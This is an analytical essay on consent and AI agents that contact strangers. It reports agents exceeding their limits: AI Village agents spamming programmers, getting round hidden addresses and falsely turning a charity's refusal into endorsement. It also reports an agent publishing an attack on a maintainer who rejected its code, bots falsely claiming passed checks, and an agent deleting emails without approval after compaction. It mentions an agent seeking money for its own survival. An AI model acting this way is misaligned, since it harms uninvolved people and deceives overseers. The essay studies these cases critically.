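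### The AI Village's week of kindness

The American non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI models from several companies their own computers, email accounts and a shared group chat. On December 22, 2025, its co-creator Adam Binksmith set ten agents a goal for Christmas week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces his message, which asked for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

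This condition did not require the agents to ask anyone beforehand, but it did require them to find out afterwards how people felt. The agents mostly just checked that their emails had been sent. Under a procedure they called "Law M", an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the email in its Sent folder.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and 31 on the second. Other agents wrote to craft bloggers and to programmers whose software is widely used. Hiding an email address is the closest many people come to telling strangers in advance not to write. By Christmas Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 had found a way to get addresses that programmers had hidden on their public profiles.

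By Christmas Day, a running count had reached 157 acts, though it may cover one agent or all ten. AI Digest mentions one confirmed positive reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada. On those figures, fewer than one act in a hundred had met Binksmith's condition. The agents continued even though most of the other recipients had not replied.

One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and a text encoding that most of the internet uses. It thanked him at length for his life's work. Pike posted a furious reply on social media, adding "I can’t remember the last time I was this angry." The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Claude Opus 4.5 had written to three famous programmers in about half an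 hour. Each email took roughly 15 minutes because the agent used Gmail by clicking buttons on a screen. An agent with a direct connection to a mail service would not have that limit.

Some of the emails discouraged replies. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing, in a message with "no reply needed" in its subject line. That is considerate to a busy reader, but it makes the agent less likely to learn whether the email was welcome. The email to Pike included a notice that the project publishes conversations with the agent online by default, so anyone who wrote back to object risked having the objection published.

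Two recipients objected. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had done so.

AI Digest warns that its day-by-day summary was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may contain mistakes. The same model also powered one of the agents, which is a reason to discount the summary's praise for how well the agents responded. The summary also appears to have at least one event out of order. It puts van Rossum's reply at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but in the log Willison published, the email to van Rossum went out at 18:28. Another agent may have written to him earlier, but a mistake seems more likely.

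### The ban, the guide and the form

On December 26 Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already begun preparing contributions to strangers' software projects instead, so 37 minutes later he also barred them from submitting code or comments on GitHub, which hosts many such projects. Reviewing unrequested code may well take a volunteer more time than reading an unrequested thank-you.

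The agents then wrote an internal guide called "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness", with a decision tree for judging new ideas. "Pull-based" means that a person asks for help and the agent responds. GPT-5.1 summed up the lesson as "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." This does not quite describe what had gone wrong. Everyone who got an email could say "no thanks", as Abramov and van Rossum did, but only after the email had arrived.

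Atlas Goldberg, a human who had contacted Claude Opus about an interview, suggested an opt-in page where people could request help. Within hours the agents had built a form with consent boxes and a limit on how fast requests could come in. They asked Binksmith to approve it and checked their email all afternoon, but no approval arrived. The agents wrote notes so they could resume the work later, and apparently did not treat his silence as permission to launch.

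Willison mainly objected that Sage had let software send unsolicited email without human review. He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" because it led some readers to blame Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in the experiment. Recipients who wanted to complain to the operator had to work out who that was.

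Binksmith replied that the agents needed real accounts because the project studies how well they handle real tasks. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but said people had reacted worse than expected and that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him defending such observation of agents as "generally valuable and important".

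He was probably right that the emails took up little time, since deleting one takes seconds, but Pike was plainly angry about something else. A thank-you note is worth having because somebody meant it, and Willison thought one from an AI system could not feel meaningful. The experiment was useful to Sage and its audience, but it annoyed people who had no part in it.

Sage had also had a warning. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, describes how Claude agents in the village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

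One of those falsehoods is especially important for consent because it presented a refusal as support. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and asked charities to use it. Two representatives of Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, separately declined. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of further emails, the agents exaggerated this claim until they were telling other charities that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and the claim of support in its stored notes. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie.

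The December ban was an instruction, not a technical barrier. Willison first thought that Sage should have switched off the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open another account. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the project has since replaced the ban with a rule that its staff must approve each contact with a stranger.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the village's events "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can happen but not how common it is. Each model ran as a single copy with its own accumulated memory, so another copy might have behaved differently. Tekofsky also writes that the spam happened "without human prompting". Nobody had told the agents to email strangers, but Binksmith had given the agents email accounts and asked for as many acts as possible towards a variety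 of people.

### Amazon's "Buy for Me"

Amazon introduced a shopping agent called "Buy for Me" in 2025. Amazon's app shows products from independent shops under the label "other brands". When a shopper presses a button, the agent orders the product from the shop's own website with the shopper's payment and delivery details. The shopper is the principal, Amazon is the operator and the shop is a third party. PPC Land reports that the service grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million by November 2025.

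Amazon's "Buy For Me" featured products from many shops that had not agreed to appear there. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026) describes the case of Angie Chua, who runs a California stationery brand and had avoided selling on Amazon since 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from Amazon email addresses, many for products she no longer sold or had out of stock. The listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of pants. After Chua posted a video about this, Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothes in Utah, searched Amazon and found her catalogue of 4,000 products.

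The listings caused problems that shoppers would not see. One of Stewart's suppliers forbids shops to sell its goods on Amazon, and she had to assure the supplier that she had not listed them there. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells wholesale through a password-protected part of her website, where approved retailers can buy without paying sales tax. She found that she could buy one of the wholesale products through "Buy for Me". If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe the tax.

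A seller who ships an order accepts that sale, but she has not necessarily agreed to have Amazon display her catalogue, especially if she does not know that it does. Stewart received about 16 orders from November onwards and shipped some of them before she realised where they came from. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), another stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, says she did not worry at first because "We were getting customers," but then people began to complain.

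Amazon's agent bought from these shops, and Amazon published listings of their goods. The purchases are fairly easy to defend, since a shop that sells to the public has invited orders and the shopper could have placed the order herself. Most of the complaints were about the listings. Emi Moon, a digital artist in Ohio, did not want customers to associate her brand with Amazon at all. She told Modern Retail that she would prefer such services to be opt-in.

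Amazon said it was testing the service, which it said helps shoppers discover brands and businesses find customers. It said feedback had been positive, but gave no figures, and that it promptly removes any business that asks by email. According to its guidance for sellers, the product details come from the shops' own websites, but Amazon may modify them for display. PPC Land wrongly reported that sellers could not opt out. Chua did opt out, but she said that incomplete listings with jumbled versions of her product names stayed up after Amazon told her they were gone.

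The email opt-out helps only shopkeepers who know about the listings, and several found out from Chua's video or from a puzzling order. Amazon could have contacted them first, since an agent that can fill in a shop's checkout page can also send the shop a question. The retail analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that Amazon normally makes brands apply, wait for an invitation or set up their own listings, so the company already knew how to run an opt-in system. Amazon would presumably have listed far fewer products if it had asked first.

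The number of shops that objected is uncertain. Chua's online survey had drawn 145 responses when Modern Retail reported on it, and eWEEK's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* reports that more than 180 businesses contacted her. These owners were responding to someone who was already angry at Amazon, and the share that objected can't be calculated from either figure without the total number of shops listed.

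The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for independent businesses, wants states and cities to make platforms get permission first. It points to food delivery apps, which used to add restaurants without asking. Several states and scores of local governments have since banned the practice. ILSR also calls Amazon hypocritical because of the demands Amazon has made of Perplexity. One business owner has complained to Washington's attorney general.

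### Agents in open-source projects

Many open-source software projects invite strangers to improve their code. On GitHub, a contributor sends a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to review. An agent that sends a pull request is answering a public invitation, unlike an agent that emails Rob Pike. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, made that invitation when a contribution took a person some effort.

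In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*, the maintainer of a popular list of tools for AI agents reports that in early 2026 the list went from a handful of good pull requests a day to 20, 50 or more. The maintainer suspected that agents were writing many of them, and added a note to the contributor instructions saying that automated agents could "opt-in" to faster approval by putting three robot emojis in their pull request titles. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the emojis. The maintainer thought that eight of the other 19 also came from bots, which would bring the bot share to a little over 70%.

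The fast track was a trick, and the maintainer actually gave priority to submissions without the emojis. The trick worked, which shows that many agents read a project's instructions and act on them. They would presumably also read an honest note asking them to stay away, but the trick doesn't show whether they would obey one that offered them nothing. The article also describes bots that falsely reported passing the required checks. A project that relies on agents to say what they are or what they have done will sometimes get false answers.

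In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub describes a stronger remedy, which is that maintainers can now limit pull requests to people they already work with or switch them off entirely. GitHub says AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing contributions but not the effort of reviewing them. It admits that these restrictions can shut out well-meaning newcomers. A project that uses them moves from an opt-out rule to an opt-in rule for everybody, because it cannot reliably apply the stricter rule only to agents.

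### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, intended to make the code slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. He explains in one of several posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted somebody to learn from it, and he didn't think the agent would.

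The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It then linked to the post in the public discussion of its code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records the case as an allegation and notes that Shambaugh disputes some of the claims about him. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

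The attack on Shambaugh was a response to a refusal he had every right to make, though nobody needs a maintainer's consent to criticise him. Simmons's fifth condition for tacit consent was that objecting must not have extremely bad consequences, and opt-out rules similarly assume that a person can say no safely. Other maintainers who hear of the case have some reason to hesitate before refusing an agent's code.

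Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had made them up, and withdrew the article. Shambaugh knew a lot about agents and had time to publish his own account the same day. Most people in his position would have neither the knowledge nor the time.

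It is still uncertain how far a human directed the attack. The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody reviewed the post before it went up. The operator usually sent the agent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

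The operator also shared a file that set the agent's personality. It contained instructions such as "Don’t stand down" and one to support free speech, but no instruction to be cruel. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of those lines had appeared.

Shambaugh found that the agent had been active on GitHub for 59 hours without a long break, and that it had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software produced most of the activity, since a person would have slept, but it cannot rule out a single instruction from the operator. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are one careful person's guesses, based partly on a statement from someone with a reason to play down their role.

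It was reasonable at the time to doubt that the agent had acted on its own. Willison (2026) thought an agent like this might well act that way unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could also easily tell it to. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from humans pretending to be AI. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that puts the share at 54%.

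Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the attack matters less than people think, because the post did him the same harm either way. But it matters more for choosing a remedy. If the agent acted without direction, a careful operator could have prevented the attack by reading posts before they went up. An operator who wanted the attack would have approved the post, and the only remedy then is to identify the operator, who in this case never gave a name.

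### Letters to researchers

Some agents have written to people because of what those people study. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, drawing partly on a New York Times report, describes three cases from 2026. "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5, offered its perspective to help with Cameron Berg's research. Berg had published a paper on whether language models report subjective experience. Another agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to help pay for its continued existence. A third told Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, that "your work addresses questions I actually face".

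These emails were closer to ordinary letters than the AI Village's emails were. Each concerned the recipient's own published work, and a human student who sent Berg or Shevlin a similar message would have done nothing wrong. The request to Ord is harder to treat as an ordinary letter, because the sender asked for money and presented its survival as depending on it. An operator could send the same appeal to every academic who has written about AI welfare.

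In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published on September 2, 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier shared two emails that AI agents had sent him. He calls the emails "vaguely coherent" and notes that humans write to him about random security problems too. The first agent, which called itself Tenner, wrote that it had received a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The second agent had examined the sign-up forms of 257 online communities and reported that eight contained an instruction meant to catch bots, much like the note about robot emojis.

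A reader asked how autonomous such agents are, since people sometimes pass off their own odd behaviour as an AI's. "Possibly," Schneier replied. "Both of them read like AI speak." Style can suggest that a model wrote the words, but it can't show whether somebody told the model to write to Schneier. Even by its own account, Tenner had an operator who set its goal and its rules, including a rule never to claim to be human when someone sincerely asked.

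Tenner also complained in its email that websites turned it away exactly as they would a bot that hid what it was, although it said it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted. Tenner's word is weak evidence, but the list maintainer's trick similarly sent agents that marked themselves as bots to the back of the queue. This matters for every rule requiring agents to identify themselves, because operators who learn of it will have a reason to leave the mark off.

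## Should an agent build its own consent mechanism?

An agent can write a consent mechanism faster than most people could read it. The agents in AI Village built their opt-in form within hours, though AI Digest records that they also asked a human to approve it. Another agent might put its form straight into use. The argument against letting it do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A consent mechanism fixes what silence means, how long people have to answer and what refusing costs them.
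2. Whoever gains from an act should not fix these terms alone.
3. An agent pursuing a task gains from the acts that complete it, or its operator does.
4. So neither of them should alone write the terms that license those acts.

Even a company that sincerely wants to know whether shopkeepers welcome its messages may give them two days to object instead of a month, because two days seems reasonable to someone waiting to start.

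### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't specify what a person agrees to by saying yes. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personalised agent that one person brought into an existing group. Agreeing to Liv's presence did not mean agreeing to what it did with members' words, and most members would not have known what to ask about that. One of them tested whether Liv would leak gossip and trusted it more when it refused, but the test did not show what Liv stored.

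Whoever writes a consent mechanism doesn't always control its terms. In Canada, for example, a commercial email must let people unsubscribe "easily, quickly and at no cost", according to Law FAQs, so the sender cannot make it hard to refuse. Some of Simmons's conditions are also beyond the writer's control, since an agent that writes a deadline into its terms still cannot make a stranger read them.

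Premise 3 requires only that an agent treat a yes as progress and a no as an obstacle, not that it have interests. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass ran a novelty mug business. Threatened with termination if it made no sale, Cass sent unsolicited emails to about 200 recipients, including a journalist. Few of the recipients would have wanted Cass to decide how long they had to object.

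Some agents do not benefit when people fail to respond. For example, an agent that a tenants' association runs to deal with the landlord gains nothing when a tenant fails to answer the landlord's notice, so it could reasonably draft the terms on which the landlord may enter a flat. Having one agent check another does not help if the same company runs both, as Meta does with Muse and Sentinel.

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack. Companies write their own unsubscribe links, and nobody thinks they need an outsider's approval. Robots.txt began without legal authority. If people who gain from an act may never write its terms, it is hard to see why these arrangements seem acceptable.

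### Stopping an agent and licensing one

Stop mechanisms seem acceptable because they can only restrict the actor, so if one fails, the person affected is roughly where she would have been without it. A permission mechanism allows an act that would otherwise be forbidden. If it counts a missed message as a yes, the person loses a protection she had.

Which kind a mechanism is depends on what happens when nobody answers. If the agent may then do something it was not allowed to do before, the mechanism treats silence as permission.

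An operator can later treat a stop mechanism as permission, for example by defending its fiftieth message because nobody clicked "unsubscribe". A stop mechanism can also leave people worse off if it replaces a better one. If an agent's footer makes a web form the only valid way to refuse, replying "please leave me alone" no longer counts. An agent may therefore write its own stop mechanism, provided that it also obeys a clear refusal in any other form.

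Premise 2 is still too strong, because people who gain from an act routinely ask for permission on their own terms. Someone who asks to park in a neighbour's drive gains from a yes and chooses how to ask. This is harmless because she may not park there if the neighbour says nothing. She cannot, however, put a note through his door saying that she will park there from Monday unless he objects. The argument therefore works against mechanisms in which an interested party decides that silence, or anything else short of a clear yes, counts as permission. It does not rule out asking for a clear yes, although American banks' success in selling overdraft coverage shows that such requests need limits too.

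Suppose an agent publishes a web page offering free proofreading to charities, with a form to fill in. A charity that ignores the page receives nothing, so the operator can publish it without consulting anyone. The agent can also write to charities that sign up. Canadian regulations published in the Canada Gazette (2013) exempt messages from the anti-spam law's main rules if they answer a request or enquiry. But if the agent emails 5,000 charities to tell them about the form, each email is an unsolicited message to a stranger, however carefully the form is designed.

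The 48-hour notice to a builder is harder to classify, because the same words can be used to invite objections or to seek consent. If the page is accurate and fair, it needs no consent, and the notice only gives him a chance to object. If the page would reproduce his private messages, the homeowner may well need his consent, and she would be relying on his silence to provide it. Before the agent sends the notice, she has to decide whether she may publish. The agent also has to take account of any reply. An automatic reply that the builder is away until Tuesday is good evidence that he has not read the notice, so the agent can't treat his silence on Sunday as consent or as a lack of objection.

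Sharing one agent's refusal list with other operators can hurt the people on it. A plumber who told one rude agent to stop might still want the work that other agents bring. If her refusal reached all of them, she would lose that work without knowing why, and a competitor could add her name on purpose. Sharing the list also gives her address to operators who did not have it, a risk the FTC worried about with a do-not-email registry. The agent should pass her refusal on only if she asks it to.

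### Asking is an act too

Asking for consent takes a person's time and may itself be unwanted contact. Canada's anti-spam law, the Government of Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), counts an emailed request for consent to marketing as a commercial message, so the sender needs express or implied consent before asking. The law firm Lavery advised companies that, with some exceptions, they would not be able to ask electronically. The law exempts two-way voice conversations "between individuals", so a person may telephone to ask, but an AI caller probably cannot rely on this exemption.

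British law led to the same result in two cases from March 2017. The ICO (2017), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the airline Flybe £70,000 for sending more than 3.3 million emails to people who had told the airline they did not want marketing. The emails, titled "Are your details correct?", invited recipients to update their preferences and offered a chance to enter a prize draw. The ICO also fined Honda's European motor company £13,000 for 289,790 emails that asked customers whether they wanted to hear from the company.

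Honda had believed its emails were customer service that would help it comply with data protection law. Steve Eckersley, the ICO's head of enforcement, answered that sending such emails without the right consent "is still marketing and it is against the law". In July the ICO also fined the price comparison site Moneysupermarket £80,000. Osborne Clarke (2017) reports that the company had sent 7.1 million emails in ten days to customers who had opted out, and that the emails included a section called "Preference Centre Update".

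The decision against Flybe is easy to defend, since a company that keeps asking people who have refused is not respecting the refusal. Honda's case is more difficult. RPC's *ICO issues fines for emails seeking consent to marketing* (2017) explains that Honda's customers had given some indication of consent, but a design fault had kept the company from recording their specific preferences. Honda could have treated the missing record as a no, which would have lost it some sales without harming its customers, though asking them again may have seemed the honest thing to do. Honda was fined about 4.5 pence per email and Flybe about 2 pence, although Flybe's conduct was worse.

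Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines Flybe and Honda* (2017) adds that each case seems to have rested on a single complaint. If so, an operator that judged Flybe's campaign by the number of complaints would have concluded that almost no one objected, even though every recipient had already opted out.

These rules cover marketing, so they would not stop an agent from asking its user's friend whether it may keep a note of her allergies. The question is worth asking because she can answer it in a few seconds and the note could last for years. But an agent that asked about everything would tire people. Jenkins and colleagues expect constant requests to make people answer out of habit instead of making an informed choice, as cookie banners did.

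### Whether a refusal lasts

A stop mechanism is of little use if the agent forgets the refusal. In early 2026 the AI safety researcher Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. According to her account, quoted by Willison, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails.

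A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, many agents summarize the work so far, discard the original text and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated Yue's case with an open model in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction not to act.

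Across a larger set of tests, the summaries retained on average only 17% of such instructions. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Extracting such instructions, storing them separately and adding them to each summary worked better, preserving more than 90%. Even so, an agent that retains 90% of 200 people's requests to stop may still write to 20 of those people again.

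In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. These results concern instructions from the agent's own user. Summaries would probably drop a stranger's refusal more often, because it may be one line in one of many emails.

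An agent can also exceed the consent it was given if its long-term memory drops the limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a piece of information but lost its source's limits on using it. For example, a customer might give her phone number for one delivery, and the agent might later remember only the number. Labelling each memory with what its source had authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Withdrawn consent needs similar care, because when facts changed, agents that only added new memories did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that cancelled outdated entries stayed accurate.

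A surer method is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, enforce the refusal. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* (2026) describes one such attempt. Its author is one of the two AI agents that run a small experimental business with a human operator. The agents' sales emails ended with the line "Reply STOP and we will not email again," but for about two weeks no code enforced this promise. On May 3, 2026, the agents found their first STOP, about eleven hours after it had arrived, and wrote the code that morning.

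Before sending each email, the program rereads the list of people who have refused, so an agent that has been running for days cannot use an old copy. If the recipient's address is on the list, the program does not send the email, and if it can't find the list, it sends nothing. The work took about half an hour of coding plus tests, so the effort of building a reliable stop mechanism is a poor reason for not having one.

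According to the account, the business also sends chat messages and posts comments on other sites, where only a written rule protects people who have refused. The program matches exact email addresses and cannot tell that an address and a username belong to the same person. The report that nobody on the list has received another email is weak evidence that the program works, because it appeared on the day the program started, when the list held one person.

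The account also does not mention a privacy problem with the list, which sits in the project's code repository. The account names the list and directs readers to the repository. If the repository is public, refusing the agency's emails exposes a person's address. The account also uses what looks like a real person's email address as an example. The agents had considered carefully what silence and refusal would mean, but they overlooked this risk of refusing, which someone on the recipients' side would probably have noticed.

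An opt-out list kept in a file survives the end of a session and a change of model, but it is harder to carry over to a new operator. A stranger who says "stop" usually cannot know which company runs the agent or whether the user will switch products next month. The stranger's refusal should therefore bind the user as well as the operator, and the user should carry it over when switching. However, the user may not know what the agent has promised. Kadaboina notes that under a uniform American law on electronic transactions, a contract that software makes can bind the person it acts for even if that person is unaware of it. A promise to stop emailing may not be a contract, but the user can hardly keep it without knowing about it.

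Somebody also has to receive the refusal. Canada's law requires the contact details in a commercial email to work for at least 60 days. An agent meant to exist for only 24 hours, like Tenner, cannot meet such a requirement unless its operator answers the mail afterwards. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when several agents share a task, one may carry on after a person has withdrawn consent from another.

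People also need somewhere to complain when an agent ignores a refusal. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public sources about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only one gave a clear way to challenge an agent's action. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that they have not published, though these would be of little use to a stranger.

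### Emergency research without consent

American hospitals sometimes test treatments on people who have not agreed, because a patient may arrive unconscious and need treatment too quickly to wait for a relative. The federal rule for this situation, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, is the closest established model for a system that acts on people before they can answer.

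The researchers, who gain from the study, may not approve it themselves. An institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people, must approve it, with the agreement of a doctor who has no other part in the study. The board must find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that the study could directly benefit the patients, and that getting consent is not feasible. Before the study begins, someone must consult the communities the patients will come from and publish the plans and risks. During the study, an independent committee monitors the data, and the researchers try to reach a relative in time for the relative to object. Afterwards, they must tell the patient or family as soon as they can, and anyone may withdraw without penalty.

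The rule does not treat these measures as a substitute for consent. FDA's guidance *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) rejects the idea that a community can consent on behalf of its members. It lets each review board decide whether to offer an opt-out, such as a bracelet or a wallet card. The study must be justified without treating anyone's silence as consent.

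That caution is justified, because publicity reaches few of the people who later become patients. A recent trial of sedatives held nine town hall meetings across five regions, which drew 156 people in total, according to *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*. An earlier trial gave blood plasma to badly injured people in air ambulances, and anyone who wanted to opt out could request a bracelet by email or phone. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) later interviewed 93 patients and relatives for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. None remembered hearing about the trial beforehand or knew about the bracelets. Eight of them (8.6%) would have opted out.

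About 88% nevertheless accepted that the researchers had enrolled them or their relative without consent. The interviews covered only 70 of the 169 patients at that site, and people who resented the trial may have been less willing to talk. Approval also fell to about 80% when the interviewer asked people to imagine that the treatment had not worked. Even so, a large majority approved, although the opt-out had never reached them. This is good evidence that people can find it acceptable to be acted on without consent. It is equally good evidence that the researchers could not infer people's wishes from their failure to opt out.

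Most agents could not meet the conditions of this rule. A shopkeeper, unlike an unconscious patient, can answer an email, even if the operator finds it inconvenient to ask her. She also gains little from a sales offer. If hospitals need outside approval when lives are at stake, an operator has a weak case for approving its own exception to sell something.

Outside review need not be too slow for software. In *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent*, a small trial of emergency hormone treatment, the FDA gave approval in 31 days and two review boards took 25 and 24 days. A company that plans to let an agent contact strangers on behalf of millions of users could wait a month for someone independent to examine the terms once. Such a review would be excessive for a hobbyist with one agent, who can avoid the need for it by having the agent stop when people object, ask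 when it needs a yes, and never treat silence as permission.

### What agents could usefully build

Agents can still help with consent mechanisms, and they could be good at drafting them. A housing cooperative might ask its agent for a rule on when the agent may read the residents' group chat. The agent could produce three versions in a minute and explain how each treats a resident who never answers. The residents would then change the draft and vote on it. Their vote would bind the residents, but it could not permit the agent to keep files on their visitors. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* points to Botender, a system in which a community designs its bots together, as one route to collective consent. Liv's user had skipped that step by bringing in their own agent.

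Agents can also offer an opt-out where none exists, such as an unsubscribe link in a thank-you note or a way for people who do not use Muse to have their pages deleted. Adding one takes nothing away from anyone. Operators should not have to wait for a regulator's permission, because people would have no opt-out in the meantime.

Urgent warnings are the strongest case for contacting someone without asking first. Suppose an agent that is ordering flowers discovers that the florist's website displays other customers' card numbers. Asking the florist whether she wants a warning would delay it, and most people would be glad to hear about the problem. Canada's law similarly lets a company send safety or recall information to a product's buyers without their consent, although the message must still identify the sender and include a way to unsubscribe.

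Damien Charlotin, in a comment on Schneier's post, argues that agents should contact third parties in some circumstances, such as whistleblowing or seeking legal advice. He has set up a contact point where agents can send legal enquiries. This avoids much of the difficulty, because the recipient has invited the messages and set the terms.

A false alarm from an agent burdens the recipient more than an ordinary unwanted email, because she has to investigate it. If many agents notice the same fault, she may also receive the same warning hundreds of times. A responsible warning would therefore go out once, with evidence that she can check and the name of a person who can answer questions. It would not include an offer to fix the problem for a fee, since an agent that earns money from warnings has a reason to find more things to warn about.

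## Which default for which kind of act

No single default suits everything an agent does. Requiring consent in advance for every act would stop an agent from sending a plumber a first enquiry, while allowing every act until someone objects would let it forward a tenant's medical letter to her landlord without asking her. Six facts about an act help in choosing a rule for it: how badly it could hurt someone, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, whether they already deal with the principal, how hard it is for them to object, and whether they will learn of it.

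### Applying the criteria

Scoring an act on each point and adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a good mark in one place could hide a terrible one in another. An agent that gives a violent man his former wife's address affects only one person. It works better to ask three questions in order:

1. Will the person learn of the act while her objection can still change something? If not, an opt-out rule gives her nothing, and the choice is between letting the agent act freely and requiring a yes.
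2. What is the worst the act could plausibly do to any one person, and could anybody repair it? If the harm would be serious and lasting, the agent should normally have a yes, even if most people would not mind.
3. If the harm is small or repairable, how many people share it, do they already deal with the principal, and what would refusing cost them? A large number of strangers who will seldom bother to refuse points towards opt-in.

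The second question includes the word "normally" because people cannot always forbid acts that harm them. For example, an accurate review may drive customers away from a builder for years, but nobody needs his consent to publish it.

The default should depend on whether anybody can repair an act's consequences, which reversibility alone does not show. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection regulator, recommends human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, and its examples include sending messages, making payments and permanently deleting data. Neither an email agreeing to meet on Tuesday nor one leaking a diagnosis can be unsent, but the consequences of the first are usually easier to repair. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out that restoring an old file does not retract a software release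 that other people have already copied.

A prior relationship also permits less than it seems to. A customer who bought a lamp expects the shop's agent to contact her about the lamp, but not to ask about her mother's operation, even if she mentioned it when she arranged the delivery.

For the acts that agents perform most often, the three questions lead to these defaults:

| Act | What decides it | Default |
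|---|---|---|
| Replying to someone who wrote first | She started the exchange and can end it with a word | Allowed until she says stop |
| One message to a stranger, which a person has approved | The harm is small, and she sees the message herself | Allowed once; no answer means no second message |
| Bulk contact | The total cost is large, and few people will bother to object | Opt-in, except for urgent warnings |
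| Reading public pages | The owner seldom notices a visit, but one visit does little harm | Allowed unless the site refuses; opt-in for building a profile of a private person |
| Publishing about a named person | Copies remain, and she may never see the page | No consent needed for accurate, fair text that a person has checked; opt-in for private facts |
| Disclosing someone's data | Nobody can take the data back, and she seldom learns who has it | Opt-in, unless she gave the data for that purpose |
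| Transacting | The other side sees the offer and can decline it | Allowed where a seller invites orders, until it refuses agents; opt-in for listing its goods elsewhere |

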